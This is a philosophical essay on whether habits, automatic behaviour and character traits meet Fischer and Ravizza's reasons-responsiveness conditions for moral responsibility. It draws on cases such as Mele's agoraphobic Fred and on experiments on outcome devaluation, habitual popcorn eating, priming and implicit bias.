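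The widest description of the mechanism covers the whole driver, including her ability to deliberate and to remember promises. *Mechanisms that respond to reasons* (2012) supports this description, since it holds that people, to the extent that they are agents, are themselves mechanisms that respond to reasons. The driver then passes easily, because she would be the one dealing with the barrier whether she did so by habit or by deliberation. But the patient whose leg swings at the doctor's tap may also pass, since she too is a person who deliberates well. To exclude her reflex, we have to ask whether she was responsive to reasons in moving her leg at that moment. That depends on how the movement came about, which is what Fischer and Ravizza introduced mechanisms to describe.

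The monitored habit seems the best description, because it includes everything that was going on in the driver and leaves out capacities that were idle. But the device in Brown's brain was also monitoring and would also have intervened, yet Fischer leaves it out when he describes how Brown acted. Fischer defends this with a similar case, in which a man decides not to bother saving a drowning child while a device stands ready to ensure that decision. He and Ravizza say that one should hold the actual mechanism fixed and "subtract" the irresistible urges that would occur only if the device fired. The return of the driver's attention would also occur only in a case that did not happen, so a critic can fairly ask why Fischer may subtract the device's intervention but keep the driver's.

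The most natural answer is that the watchfulness is the driver's own, while the device belongs to the villain. She is also watching for reasons, such as a closed road, whereas the device only checks what Brown is about to decide. But if this is right, ownership helps determine what the mechanism is. Fischer and Ravizza instead present ownership as a further condition on a mechanism already identified.

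Fischer and Ravizza offer no general rule for identifying the relevant mechanism and rely on intuition, though Fischer has suggested that the difficulties are not fatal to the theory. Intuition distinguishes Brown's reasoning from electronic stimulation of his brain, but it helps less with the driver, because people would say both that she turned off out of habit and that she was watching the road. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* (2012) defends a common-sense account of the relevant mechanisms and a much stronger requirement of responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza's. The stronger requirement may matter more for habits, because it makes it harder for a process to qualify as responsive because of one conveniently chosen case.

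### Testing the agent instead

Carl Ginet proposes to avoid the problem by dropping mechanisms. He would require instead that the agent herself, at the time of the action, would recognise and act on a suitable pattern of reasons to do otherwise. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, make the same change, because they think that whether we excuse someone depends on her capacities, not those of her mechanisms. McKenna has also defended an agent-based account. This approach clearly helps with habits, since nobody has to decide where the driver's habit ends and her deliberation begins.

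Frankfurt's examples pose a difficulty for accounts that require the agent himself to be responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza can set aside the device in Brown's head because they test only his ordinary reasoning. Someone who tests Brown himself needs another way to set it aside, because the device would have made him kill his neighbour whatever the reasons against it.

Ginet considers Brown with the dispositions he actually had and ignores those he would have had once the device intervened. Fischer likes the suggestion but suspects that the old problem will return, because we now need a criterion for when an imagined Brown still counts as the agent as he actually was. The driver example supports his suspicion. She was actually half listening to the radio, and if we imagine her staring at a barrier, it is no easier to say whether she is still "the agent as she actually was" than to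 say whether her habit is still operating.

Brink and Nelkin instead accept that a responsible wrongdoer must have been able to do otherwise. They think that blame is fair only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. But they understand this ability as a general one, consisting of capacities and opportunities that nothing relevantly impairs at the time. A device that stays idle impairs nothing, so Brown has the ability, though they grant that he lacks it in another sense. Brown is therefore still responsible, but Brink and Nelkin, unlike Fischer and Ravizza, have to say that he had a fair opportunity to avoid a killing that the device made certain. But the same theory can also explain why coercion excuses people whose capacities are intact. Someone who drives a getaway car because a robber is threatening her child may have no fair opportunity to use her capacities.

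In *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, Vargas (2013) thinks that psychological research on automatic behaviour threatens theories based on responsiveness to reasons. He thinks these theories can largely survive, but only if philosophers abandon several familiar assumptions about responsible agency. Elsewhere he uses a counterfactual test for whether a wrongdoer could respond to moral considerations. *A Critical Examination of Vargas’s Agency Cultivation Model of Responsibility* objects that one can fill in the details of this test only after settling the issues it should resolve.

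A similar objection applies to every account considered so far. To decide which imagined evenings are relevant to the driver, we first need a view of what she was able to notice tonight. Moving from mechanisms to agents changes where we make this judgement, but we still have to make it. The agent-based accounts therefore seem to have no great advantage for habits, and Brown's case is harder for them to explain.

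### Fred and the fire

Alfred Mele's example of Fred tests weak reactivity, the lenient half of Fischer and Ravizza's standard. Fred is agoraphobic and has not left his house for ten years, although his family has pleaded with him and offered him many incentives. He even misses his daughter's wedding. He is not responsible for having the phobia (if he were, Fischer and Ravizza would trace his responsibility back to how he acquired it). But Fred is more afraid of fire than of going out, and if his house had been on fire that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. Weak reactivity requires only one possible case in which he acts on a sufficient reason to leave, and this is such a case. The theory therefore implies that he is responsible for staying at home, but Mele doubts that he is.

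Fischer and Ravizza accept the implication and reply that Fred may be responsible without being blameworthy. Given Mele's description, they would not be inclined to blame him. They mainly want to distinguish him from someone with an irresistible urge, and from someone whose brain another person manipulates to keep him indoors. Those two lack control, whereas Fred's urge is strong but resistible. They add that because reactivity is "all of a piece", Fred's mechanism can respond even to the reason he actually had, the wedding. They suggest that a theory of blame could consider how drastic an incentive he needs.

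This reply gives a humane verdict, but its claims fit together badly. If Fred knew he should go to his daughter's wedding and could have gone, it is unclear why he escapes blame for missing it. The obvious explanation is that going would have been terribly hard for him. But then the difficulty determines how we should treat him, and the claim that he could have responded to the wedding as a reason to go adds very little to the explanation.

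Brink and Nelkin reject the claim that reactivity is all of a piece. They see no reason to believe that someone who would leave her home only under imminent threat of death could also leave it for ordinary reasons. They also point out that one might as well say the same of receptivity, which Fischer and Ravizza do not. The legal scholar Stephen Morse has argued that addicts can resist their cravings, since they would do so with a gun to their heads. Brink and Nelkin think that a person who could resist only under such a threat deserves at least a partial excuse. They suggest that when we judge whether someone could have overcome a fear, it may be best to consider only cases in which she faces fears of a similar kind or size. For Fred, we would then ask whether he would go out for a funeral or a sick grandchild, and apparently he would not.

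Fischer later said he was unsure about Fred and could accept a stricter reactivity condition. Under that condition, possible cases would lie in "spheres" around the actual one, and a response in the outer spheres might not be enough for responsibility. He admitted the borders may be hard to draw.

The fire may well change which mechanism Fred acts on, though everyone so far has assumed that it doesn't. If his fear of going out is the mechanism that keeps him at home, then a different mechanism, his terror of fire, makes him leave. His leaving would then tell us nothing about the first mechanism. Fred would fail even Fischer and Ravizza's test of weak reactivity, so he would not be responsible on their account. Mele's objection would no longer apply, and Fischer and Ravizza would have no reason to reply that Fred is responsible.

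They could answer that the mechanism is Fred's practical reasoning, which operates under the pressure of fear in both cases and simply receives a stronger reason in one of them. That description is natural and makes him weakly reactive. But to conclude that he could have gone to the wedding, they still need the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, so that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. The fire is poor evidence for that claim, because it shows only that a greater fear can overcome Fred's phobia, not that love for his daughter can. Fischer also subtracts urges that occur only in the imagined case, which counts against using the fire, since Fred's terror is such an urge. But one cannot subtract everything new. A thousand-dollar ticket would give Jennifer a new reluctance to go to the basketball game, and that reluctance is how she would respond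 to the price.

Fred's case is a bigger problem for habits than for deliberation. When someone deliberates, she already has the reason in mind, and it is at least plausible that if she can act on one such reason, she can act on another. A habit continues until something interrupts it, and some things interrupt it much more easily than others. A loud explosion would stop almost any habit. If one such case were enough, almost every habit would count as weakly reactive, including those that nothing less would stop. The barrier is better evidence that the driver responds to reasons than the fire is that Fred does, because the barrier is one of many ordinary things that would change what she does. A sensible standard for non-reflective mechanisms should therefore require a range of reactions in circumstances fairly close to the actual ones.

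### A reason that the habit cannot register

Fred sees the reason to go to the wedding but can't act on it. Todd and Tognazzini's Tony has the opposite problem, because he can't see the reason not to slap you, though he could act on it. Tony understands everyone's pain but yours, and Todd and Tognazzini admit that such selective blindness is hard to believe. If a friend said that breaking a promise to Jim was wrong because it was a promise, but that he saw nothing wrong with breaking one to Jill, you would suspect him of being obstinate.

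Blind spots of this kind are common with habits, as when the driver forgets her promise to collect her daughter. Her mechanism may work well in general and still miss the reason that matters tonight. Her case exactly fits Todd and Tognazzini's criticism that Fischer and Ravizza specify when a mechanism works properly in the abstract but do not connect it to the agent's actual circumstances. Todd and Tognazzini add the condition that she be able to recognise the reason actually present. She meets this condition if and only if she recognises that reason in at least one possible case with the same mechanism and the same reason.

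Whether this condition holds also depends on how one describes the mechanism. If the mechanism is only the link between exit and wheel, the condition fails, because that link could never register the promise. If it is the whole driver, the condition holds, because she could think of her daughter. If it is the monitored habit, the answer depends on the details. The condition holds if a sign for the station might jog her memory on some evenings. But it seems too easy to meet, because one possible case is enough, however remote. A driver who would remember her daughter only if the radio happened to play the girl's favourite song would also pass. Weak reactivity has the same weakness, and the remedy could be the same, which is to require recognition in a range of nearby cases.

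Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, raises a related objection to an agent-based theory, Brink's theory of normative competence. He argues that it cannot account for the moral relevance of not knowing that one is doing wrong. Someone may be able to tell right from wrong and still not know, on a particular occasion, that she is wronging anyone. Fischer and Ravizza can deal with some such cases by appealing to the separate requirement of knowledge. For habits, though, control and knowledge are hard to separate, because a habit often leads people astray by keeping a fact from coming to mind.

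### The anti-akrasia chip

Fred and Tony respond to too few reasons. Ovenden gives an example meant to show that a mechanism can respond well to reasons, and be the agent's own, even though she does not guide what she does. The example involves a chip against akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. In a case of this type, a woman who often fails to do what she thinks best asks a surgeon to implant the chip. Whenever she has judged that she should do something and her will is about to fail, the chip produces the intention to do it. She knows how the chip works and accepts responsibility for the results. One evening she judges that she should meet a friend at the airport, begins to sink back into the couch, and then gets up because the chip has taken over.

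If her reasons had been different, her judgement and action would have been different too. She also regards the process as her own. Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions therefore seem to hold, but it is natural to say that the chip got her off the couch. Ovenden assumes that guidance control requires actually guiding the action, and concludes that the two conditions are not enough for guidance control.

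Fischer and Ravizza could treat "guidance control" as a technical term and reject the assumption. That would weaken the theory, because much of its appeal comes from the example of the driver who steers the car herself. A better reply is to include the woman's judgement in the mechanism. She decides where to go, and the chip carries out her decision, much as power steering adds force to a turn of the wheel. If the mechanism is only the chip, the example looks stronger, but it is less clear that the mechanism responds to reasons, because the chip follows whatever she judges best and would carry out a foolish judgement just as reliably.

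People also use habits as a remedy for weakness of will. A man who keeps putting off exercise might train himself to put on his running shoes as soon as he gets home, so that he no longer has to persuade himself every evening. Even if the woman does not guide her walk to the door, he may still guide his run, because his habit works through his own perception and movement, and he can break it off when he feels a pain in his knee. The chip is meant to prevail when her own will gives out, so whether she guides her action may depend on whether she could still stop the chip by changing her mind. A habit that a person could not interrupt would raise the same doubt, however closely it matched their reasons.

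## What experiments show about habits and automatic judgement

Psychologists can measure how easily a reason interrupts a habit. In one standard test, called outcome devaluation, they train an animal or a person to do something for a reward, make the reward worthless, and then present the old cue. If the action stops, it depended on the value of the reward, but if it continues, the cue was enough to produce it. This is close to Fischer and Ravizza's test because it changes the reasons and leaves the trained response as it was.

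### Taking away the reward

The first devaluation experiments used rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes these experiments. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then let it eat pellets until it is full, or make it feel sick after eating them. When they return it to the lever, pressing no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn anything new about the pellets during the test. Rats press less for a food they no longer want if their training was moderate, but keep pressing if it was very long.

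Researchers have struggled to produce the same change in people. By 2018, only one published experiment had done it through extra training. In that experiment, published in 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, over either one day or three, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for three days were less likely to cut back on pressing for that snack.

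De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments and found no such effect in any of them. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times, before the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Two of the experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. The New Yorkers who trained for three days pressed 8,642 times on average, compared with 1,897 for the one-day group, but they still pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on. If anything, they cut back more than the one-day group did. The New York data were about four times as likely if the length of training made no difference as if it did.

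In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) instead reversed the effect of the action, so that responding now prevented the reward. Their test also failed to detect habits in people.

These results could mean that people stay sensitive to reasons even after thousands of repetitions, but three days is very little practice compared with the years a driver may spend taking the same exit. The problem of individuating mechanisms also applies here, because an experimenter who unplugs an electrode in front of someone gives her an obvious occasion to stop and think. If she then does the sensible thing, deliberation may have replaced the habit. De Wit and colleagues raise a similar worry about experiments that simply tell people a reward has lost its value.

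Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers can also make the opposite mistake, taking goal-directed actions for habits, if they devalue a reward only partly. Someone who would still enjoy a few more crisps has a reason to keep pressing. Some newer work, such as *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, also measures how much longer people take to respond when the rewards change. A person who switches late has still responded to the reason, so a delay alone would not show that her habit was unresponsive.

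### Stale popcorn

In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) avoided the problem of short training by studying a habit that people already had. In their first experiment, 98 people watched film trailers in a campus cinema and 60 watched music videos in a meeting room nearby. Everyone received a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. Afterwards they rated the popcorn and said how often they ate popcorn at the cinema, which was the measure of habit. In the second experiment, 89 people watched trailers in the cinema and ate with either their usual hand or the other one.

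The table gives Neal and colleagues' estimates of how much less of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale, in percentage points.

| Setting | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema (first experiment) | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Meeting room (first experiment) | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| Cinema, usual hand (second experiment) | 12 | 1 | −9 (ate more) |
| Cinema, other hand (second experiment) | 0 | 6 | 13 |

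People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. But when they ate in the cinema in their usual way, its staleness did not significantly affect how much they ate. They ate less of the stale popcorn in the meeting room, and probably also when they had to use their other hand, though that last difference just missed statistical significance.

In both of Neal and colleagues' experiments, the effect of the popcorn's freshness on how much people ate depended on habit and setting together, though neither result was very strong (p = 0.043 and p = 0.029). Their conclusion that frequent popcorn eaters ate equal amounts of stale and fresh popcorn in the cinema is less well supported, because a ten-point gap in the first experiment may be real even though it was not significant. Frequent popcorn eaters may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to habit.

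In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the habitual eaters seem to have been receptive but not reactive to the popcorn's staleness, though they rated it only after the trailers, so some may not have noticed how bad it was until somebody asked. But staleness is a minor reason to stop eating free popcorn. Almost anyone would have stopped on finding a piece of glass, so the eaters easily count as weakly reactive. They do worse on a stricter standard that requires a range of reactions in circumstances close to the actual ones.

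The change of hands gave people no new reason to avoid stale popcorn, but it seems to have let a reason they already had affect what they did. They had the capacity to respond to that reason all along, but this capacity played little part in how they usually ate.

### Automaticity and priming

John Bargh and Tanya Chartrand argued in 1999 that most everyday behaviour comes from processes triggered by people's surroundings, without conscious guidance. Part of their evidence came from priming experiments, in which something a person sees or reads affects what she does next without her realising it. In a 1996 experiment, Bargh and colleagues found that students walked more slowly down a corridor after working on a puzzle with words that suggested old age. In another, words related to rudeness made people more likely to interrupt a conversation.

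Taylor (2010), in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, challenges Fischer and Ravizza with a case like the second experiment. Ingrid completes a word puzzle about rudeness and then interrupts two people who are talking. She would not have interrupted after a neutral puzzle, and she would be shocked to learn what had influenced her. Taylor argues that such a person can have guidance control without being directly responsible, because she would not identify with an action that had this cause. He may be right that Ingrid has guidance control, since she would presumably have waited if the two had been discussing a death. But it is not obvious why the puzzle should excuse her. A bad night's sleep might also have made her more likely to interrupt, and most people would still expect her to apologise.

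The evidence for such cases has also weakened. Kittle (2022), in *Does the Automaticity in Human Behaviour Undermine Human Moral Responsibility?*, reports that Stéphane Doyen and colleagues could not reproduce the walking result in 2012, though they did find priming of another kind. In one of their experiments, the words slowed students down only when the experimenters expected them to. Kittle adds that good evidence supports semantic priming, in which reading one word, such as "doctor", makes it easier to process related words, such as "nurse". But this does not show that a puzzle can change how politely someone behaves.

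Schlosser, in *Conscious will, reason-responsiveness, and moral responsibility*, accepts the priming results but denies that they threaten responsibility. He argues that responsibility cannot require people to control each action consciously as they perform it. A driver who causes an accident because he habitually fails to indicate may be fully responsible, even though he never thought about indicating. At most, responsibility requires that he be able to control the action consciously at the time. The experiments show that people often do not use this ability, not that they lack it. For example, someone who unknowingly copies another person's posture can stop once somebody points it out. Schlosser allows for rare exceptions, such as a sharpshooter who can hit a moving target only if he lets his finger pull the trigger automatically, though even the sharpshooter decides consciously whether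 to begin.

This is a good reply to the claim that automatic behaviour is beyond people's control. It is weaker for influences people cannot detect, because nothing prompts them to use their ability. Schlosser grants that it is hard to know when to counteract such influences, but suspects general knowledge of how they work may be enough to make people responsible.

Sceptics also point to the reasons people give for what they do. Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one, and explained their choices by softness or stretchiness. When asked directly, all but one denied that position could have affected them. In a later version by Anton Kühberger and colleagues, the preference appeared when the items lay 70 centimetres apart but not when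 one centimetre apart.

Schlosser points out that these shoppers had no reason to prefer any pair, so they weren't ignoring a reason when they chose the one on the right. An experiment on responsiveness would need at least one pair that was plainly better. He finds more relevant evidence in a review by Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran of studies in which researchers gave people reasons to do things such as exercise, wear seatbelts and practise safe sex. The reasons had a medium-to-large effect on people's intentions, and the changed intentions had a small-to-medium effect on what they did. Schlosser notes that intentions are not very effective against strong habits.

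Schlosser also discusses Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience, in which 26 of 40 people gave what they believed were electric shocks of the highest strength. In later versions, most people refused when they had to inflict the pain directly and could see it. He takes this as evidence that even those who obeyed were able to respond to moral reasons. That is plausible, because seeing the victim makes the reason to stop more vivid. He draws the same conclusion from studies in which people help more when they are in a good or bad mood than in a neutral one. This argument is weaker, because a mood is not a reason to help. A change of mood, like eating with the other hand, may alter the process that produces the action, and so tell us little about what the original process could do.

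### Moral intuitions

Jonathan Haidt's "social intuitionist" model of 2001 extends the sceptical case to moral judgement. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (Setman 2022) explains that, for Haidt, quick, emotional intuitions cause most moral judgements, and people usually reason afterwards to justify what they already think. He holds that other people can change someone's mind, but mainly by giving her new intuitions. Haidt and two colleagues had found that people condemned supposedly harmless acts, such as a case of incest, but could not say what was wrong with them. They called this "moral dumbfounding".

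In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues found that people tended not to believe that the incest in Haidt's story was harmless, which gave them an ordinary reason to condemn it. Two years later, Cillian McHugh and colleagues again found some people who held to their verdict while admitting that they had no reason for it. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real, but probably less common than Haidt's first results suggested.

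Peter Railton gives a different reply to Haidt. He thinks the feeling that incest is wrong may reflect what people have learned about how such things usually turn out. Similarly, an onlooker who is horrified by a game of Russian roulette is responding to a real danger, even if no one is hurt and she cannot put the danger into words.

Railton relies on a distinction between model-free and model-based learning, which devaluation tests also help to reveal. Suppose a rat finds cheese by turning right out of a red room. In model-free learning, the rat only learns to attach a positive value to turning right there. In model-based learning, it builds an internal map that includes the cheese. If the cheese becomes worthless, a rat with a map can change course at once, while a model-free rat has to learn again from experience. Railton argues that many human intuitions come from model-based learning,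 although people are not conscious of the models. Setman adds that even the model-free rat responds to reasons in a limited way, as long as red rooms continue to have cheese to the right.

Joshua Greene objects that a good way of learning still produces bad results when the data are bad. Someone who knows another ethnic group mainly through news reports of violent crime will form a distorted picture of its members, however well her mind works. Setman accepts this. He thinks intuitions can respond to reasons, but whether they do depends on experiences that people often did not choose, so it is unclear why anyone should blame them when their intuitions fail.

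### Implicit bias

The problem is most pressing for implicit biases, which are tendencies to think less well of people from certain groups. Someone may not know she has such a bias and may sincerely reject it. In Setman's example, an implicit bias leads Judie to hire a candidate with a white-sounding name over a better-qualified black candidate.

Judie presumably notices a missing degree or a good reference in most applications, so her sensitivity to reasons is patchy rather than absent. A field experiment that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004 found a similar pattern among real employers. The researchers answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more calls than those with black-sounding names, and a better résumé helped "white" applicants more than "black" ones. The experiment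 shows that people can respond to a reason in one applicant and largely miss the same reason in another, but it cannot show whether the employers' bias was implicit or deliberate.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory may count Judie as responsive because her judgement is regular enough overall. Todd and Tognazzini's added condition is stricter, requiring that she be able to recognise this candidate's merits. She would probably have recognised them if the name had been missing, but it is unclear whether that satisfies the condition. Removing the name leaves the merits unchanged but also removes what triggered her bias, so her judgement may then come from a different mechanism.

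Some philosophers reply that Judie could have controlled her bias indirectly. Information about implicit bias is widely available, and she could have asked someone to remove the names before she read the applications, which would not have required changing the bias itself. Jules Holroyd and Daniel Kelly also suggest surrounding oneself with pictures of admired black people. A 2019 review of nearly 500 studies by Patrick Forscher and colleagues found that methods that aim to change implicit bias could shift people's scores on tests of it, usually only a little, and found little sign that behaviour changed as a result.

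Setman thinks that this appeal to indirect control leaves a gap. If Judie could have taken precautions, some further factor explains why she did not. That factor seems to excuse her if she was not responsible for it, and if she was, the same question arises about whatever explains it. He adopts an answer from Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, who say that a person's capacity to respond to reasons depends partly on her sensitivity to what other people expect of her. Blame strengthens this sensitivity, and over time it can train her intuitions as well as her deliberate choices. On this view, a factor does not excuse her if holding people responsible tends to counteract it.

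Setman explains well how intuitions can improve, though he offers no experiment showing that blame reduces bias. He explains less well what Judie could have done on the afternoon she made the decision. If she expected a colleague to review it, her concern for the colleague's opinion may have given her the capacity she needed. If she expected no review, blaming her may improve her next decision, but that wouldn't show that she had control over this one.

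### Rare errors in reliable processes

A process that responds to reasons can also fail simply because no human process is perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* discusses Randy, who promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and drives past the shop. According to a leading model of attention, the mind continually estimates how valuable it would be to attend to various things, and people attend to whatever has the highest estimate. Learning keeps the estimates roughly in line with a person's aims, so the process seems to respond to reasons, and Randy may have had control over his forgetting. But if the estimate was wrong when he passed the shop, one could also say that he acted in ignorance and has an excuse.

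Chandra Sripada turns such errors into an objection to all theories based on responsiveness, which he calls the fallibility paradox. It involves a task like the Stroop test, in which people see the names of colours printed in ink of other colours and have to name the ink. Reading is so automatic that someone who sees "red" in green ink will occasionally say "red". Suppose that a woman does a thousand of these trials, that every correct answer earns money for a children's hospital, and that she tries as hard as she can throughout. The argument then runs as follows:

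1. The process that produces her answers is extremely reliable. If the ink were a different colour, she would almost always give a different answer.
2. So she is responsive to reasons on every trial, including the few on which she makes a mistake.
3. Theories based on responsiveness therefore seem to imply that she is responsible for those mistakes.
4. But nobody can do such a task for long without a mistake. Even if she went wrong only once in 200 trials on average, her chance of a perfect thousand would be less than one per cent.
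5. It seems wrong to hold her responsible for rare errors that she is powerless to prevent.

Requiring more responsiveness does not help, because a still more reliable woman would pass the stricter test and would still make a mistake eventually.

She may have been able to avoid each particular mistake, even though she was unable to avoid them all. But it is hard to say what more she should have done on the trial that went wrong, since she was trying just as hard as on the one before. Fischer could say that she is responsible for the error without being blameworthy, as he says of Fred. The verdict is then no longer harsh, but calling her responsible again adds little.

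A third reply is that the mistake came from a different mechanism, her habit of reading, which does not respond to her reasons for naming the ink colour. This fits the Stroop test well. But if we can always blame a separate faulty mechanism, then nobody, including the driver who forgets to pick up her daughter, is responsible for any lapse.

McGeer and Pettit's view gives a more useful answer. The woman is already doing her best, so reproaching her would not make her more accurate, and her mistakes are excusable. Randy, however, might well become more careful about his promises if he were reproached. On this view, they differ less in how reliable their processes are than in whether more care would have helped. A theory of guidance control that accepted this answer would have to require more than responsiveness.

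### Which processes pass the moderate test

When people are paying attention, their simple trained responses do well on reactivity. Receptivity is harder to show, because Fischer and Ravizza require that some of the reasons a person recognises be moral ones, and the devaluation experiments, which used snacks and shocks, tested only whether people look after their own interests. For habits such as driving, the best evidence that people notice moral reasons is still everyday experience, as when a driver brakes for a child without thinking.

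The learned link between a cue and a movement fails on its own, as it did for the driver. When such a link controls what someone does, changing the room or the hand she uses may affect her behaviour more than a reason does. Monitoring helps only if the reasons that matter would interrupt the habit. The cinema-goers would presumably have noticed glass in the popcorn, but disliking the popcorn's taste did not stop them from eating it.

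The data do not show whether moral intuitions generally respond to reasons, because much depends on what a person has learned and from whom. Implicit bias is also unsettled, since someone may respond well to most reasons and badly to the one that matters, and so are habits in how people treat each other. To test the habit of the man who keeps interrupting his colleague, one would have to vary his reasons to stop while keeping the rest of the meeting the same. If he stops when she looks hurt, his habit responds to at least one moral reason. If he stops only when his boss is listening, it may respond to nothing but his own interests.

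## Control over forming, keeping and expressing a trait

Suppose the man who interrupts his colleague does so out of arrogance that does not respond to any reasons that concern her. He may still have had some control over becoming arrogant, staying arrogant, or speaking in this meeting. To judge whether any of this control is enough for responsibility, we need to know what a trait is and how it can fail to respond to reasons.

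### Traits as patterns of behaviour

Gilbert Ryle gave the simplest theory of traits in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). As Fileva explains in *Two Senses of "Why"*, Ryle thinks that calling a man vain only means saying what he would do in certain conditions. For example, if it occurred to him that an action would win other people's admiration and envy, he would do it. This theory avoids treating vanity as an agent inside him that makes him behave vainly. It also fits the fact that people show their traits on many occasions. If Jill is cold to one co-worker and warm to everyone else, she isn't an unfriendly person.

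Philosophers disagree about how varied these occasions must be, and Schlee describes three positions. On the traditional view, traits are "global", so an honest person is honest over many years and in many kinds of situation. *Character and Consistency* objects that people's behaviour depends so much on the situation that such traits often fail to predict or explain it. Defenders of "local" traits therefore accept only lasting dispositions tied to one kind of situation, such as honesty in examinations. A third theory, of "mixed" traits, divides character into many related dispositions within each area of morality. These theories differ in how much a person would have to control. A doctor who is cold only to her patients has less to change than one who is cold to everybody, and she can see from her life at home that she is capable of warmth.

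Fileva argues against Ryle that the same behaviour can come from very different motives. A man who seeks admiration may feel worthless rather than vain. If a neuroscientist were secretly manipulating his brain to make him seek it, he would not be vain either. A secret racist, meanwhile, may never say or do anything racist. Ryle's pattern of behaviour is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having the trait.

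### Traits as sensitivity to kinds of reasons

Fileva connects each trait to the kinds of reasons that move a person. An employee who gives his supervisor a birthday card may be kind, if he wants to cheer her up, or obsequious, if he wants a promotion. A trait also explains why someone acted on one reason when he could sensibly have acted on another. In one example, Abe finds a wallet containing $200 and returns it to its owner. A rational person might have kept the money, so it makes sense to ask why Abe didn't, and one answer is that he is honest. If he had found his own wallet and picked it up, nobody would look for a trait to explain it. Fileva thinks people act on different reasons because their values make some reasons more noticeable than others and more likely to move them.

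Fileva rejects Richard Brandt's view that traits are lasting desires and aversions. A lasting fear of heights is an aversion, but it isn't part of anyone's character. She also disagrees with Moreau's *Reasons and character* (2005), which describes character as a set of dispositions to respond to reasons that originate outside the person. Fileva grants that loyal people often see their reasons this way, but an observer still needs to know why a loyal person found loyalty compelling when a disloyal person in the same position would not have.

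Some traits hardly seem to involve reasons. In *Can Character Traits Be Based on Brute Psychological Facts?*, Fileva discusses a character in a novel by Amélie Nothomb who despises women because adult female bodies disgust him. He is plainly sexist, but his disgust seems no more reasoned than a dislike of the smell of petrol. Fileva argues that a difference in control does not explain why people blame each other for traits and not for mere aversions. A proud person may find it harder to grovel than someone with a phobia of spiders finds it to touch one. And an aversion would not become a trait even if a pill gave people complete control over it. So we cannot infer that the man in the meeting controls his arrogance just because arrogance is a trait.

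### Ignoring reasons and resisting change

A trait may be unresponsive to reasons on the occasions when it operates, or it may resist change when its owner has good reason to change it. Someone can have one of these problems without the other. A man may be so loyal to his brother that he lends him money for every business plan, however bad. After his wife shows him what this has done to their savings, he becomes harder to persuade over the next year. His loyalty was unresponsive to reasons when he made the loans, but it changed in response to them over time. A cautious climber may have the opposite problem. She adjusts sensibly to the wind and ice each day, but no evidence that she is too cautious in general makes her any bolder.

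A trait that operates regardless of reasons is non-responsive, even if its owner could change it. Her ability to change it matters instead to whether she is responsible for still having it.

Reasons usually change traits slowly. Fileva observes that a person can persuade herself to act generously when she doesn't feel like it, but cannot reason herself straight into wanting to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* entry describes the traditional view that virtues and vices are dispositions to feel as well as to act. On this view, someone who has to force herself to be generous is not yet a generous person. Fears are also slow to change, so a nervous passenger may accept all the evidence that flying is safe and still be afraid. A trait may therefore respond to reasons even if one good argument leaves it unchanged.

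### Three points of control

Fischer and Ravizza's book discusses "trait actions", which come from traits of character. When an action does not come from a responsive mechanism, they generally rely on tracing, as with the drunk driver. For a trait action, tracing leaves open where in the trait's history we should look.

Robert Audi's article "Responsible Action and Virtuous Character" (1991) treats responsibility for producing a trait separately from responsibility for retaining it. Other philosophers who tie responsibility to control also look at different times. Schlee reports that some emphasise a person's past choices, some her present endorsement of what she is like, and some her ability to choose differently in future. If we add the occasion on which the trait affects what she does, a person may have guidance control at three points:

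- Forming the trait: the actions that gave her the trait came from her own, moderately responsive mechanism. This makes her responsible for having acquired it.
- Keeping the trait: she has a way to weaken or remove the trait, and whether she uses it depends on such a mechanism. This makes her responsible for the trait's persistence from then on.
- Expressing the trait: whether the trait gets to affect what happens on a particular occasion depends on such a mechanism. This makes her responsible for the particular act.

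### The doctor

A 25-year-old doctor is in her first year on a cancer ward. Her patients' distress keeps her awake at night, so she trains herself to feel nothing. Whenever someone starts to cry, she looks down at the chart and goes over the next steps of the treatment in her head. Within two years, the crying no longer affects her.

When she is 35, two families complain about her manner. The hospital offers her coaching that has helped other doctors recover their feeling for patients. She understands the complaints but refuses the coaching because she sees more patients than anyone else on the ward.

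By the age of 45, she can do nothing to make herself feel her patients' distress again. One afternoon, she has to tell a man that his cancer has spread. A colleague in the next office is good at such conversations and takes them on whenever she asks, but today she doesn't ask. The man begins to shake, and she reads out the dates of his next scans.

This doctor had control at all three points. She would have stopped training herself if she had found that it made her miss symptoms or frighten children. She would have accepted the coaching if the complaints had been more serious, and she would have sent for her colleague if the patient had been very young. She is therefore responsible for having become cold, for having stayed cold after 35, and for breaking the news herself, though she seems more to blame for refusing the coaching at 35 than for training herself at 25. At 25 she was trying to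 get through her shifts, and some detachment probably makes for a better doctor. By 35 she knew that families were suffering because of her coldness.

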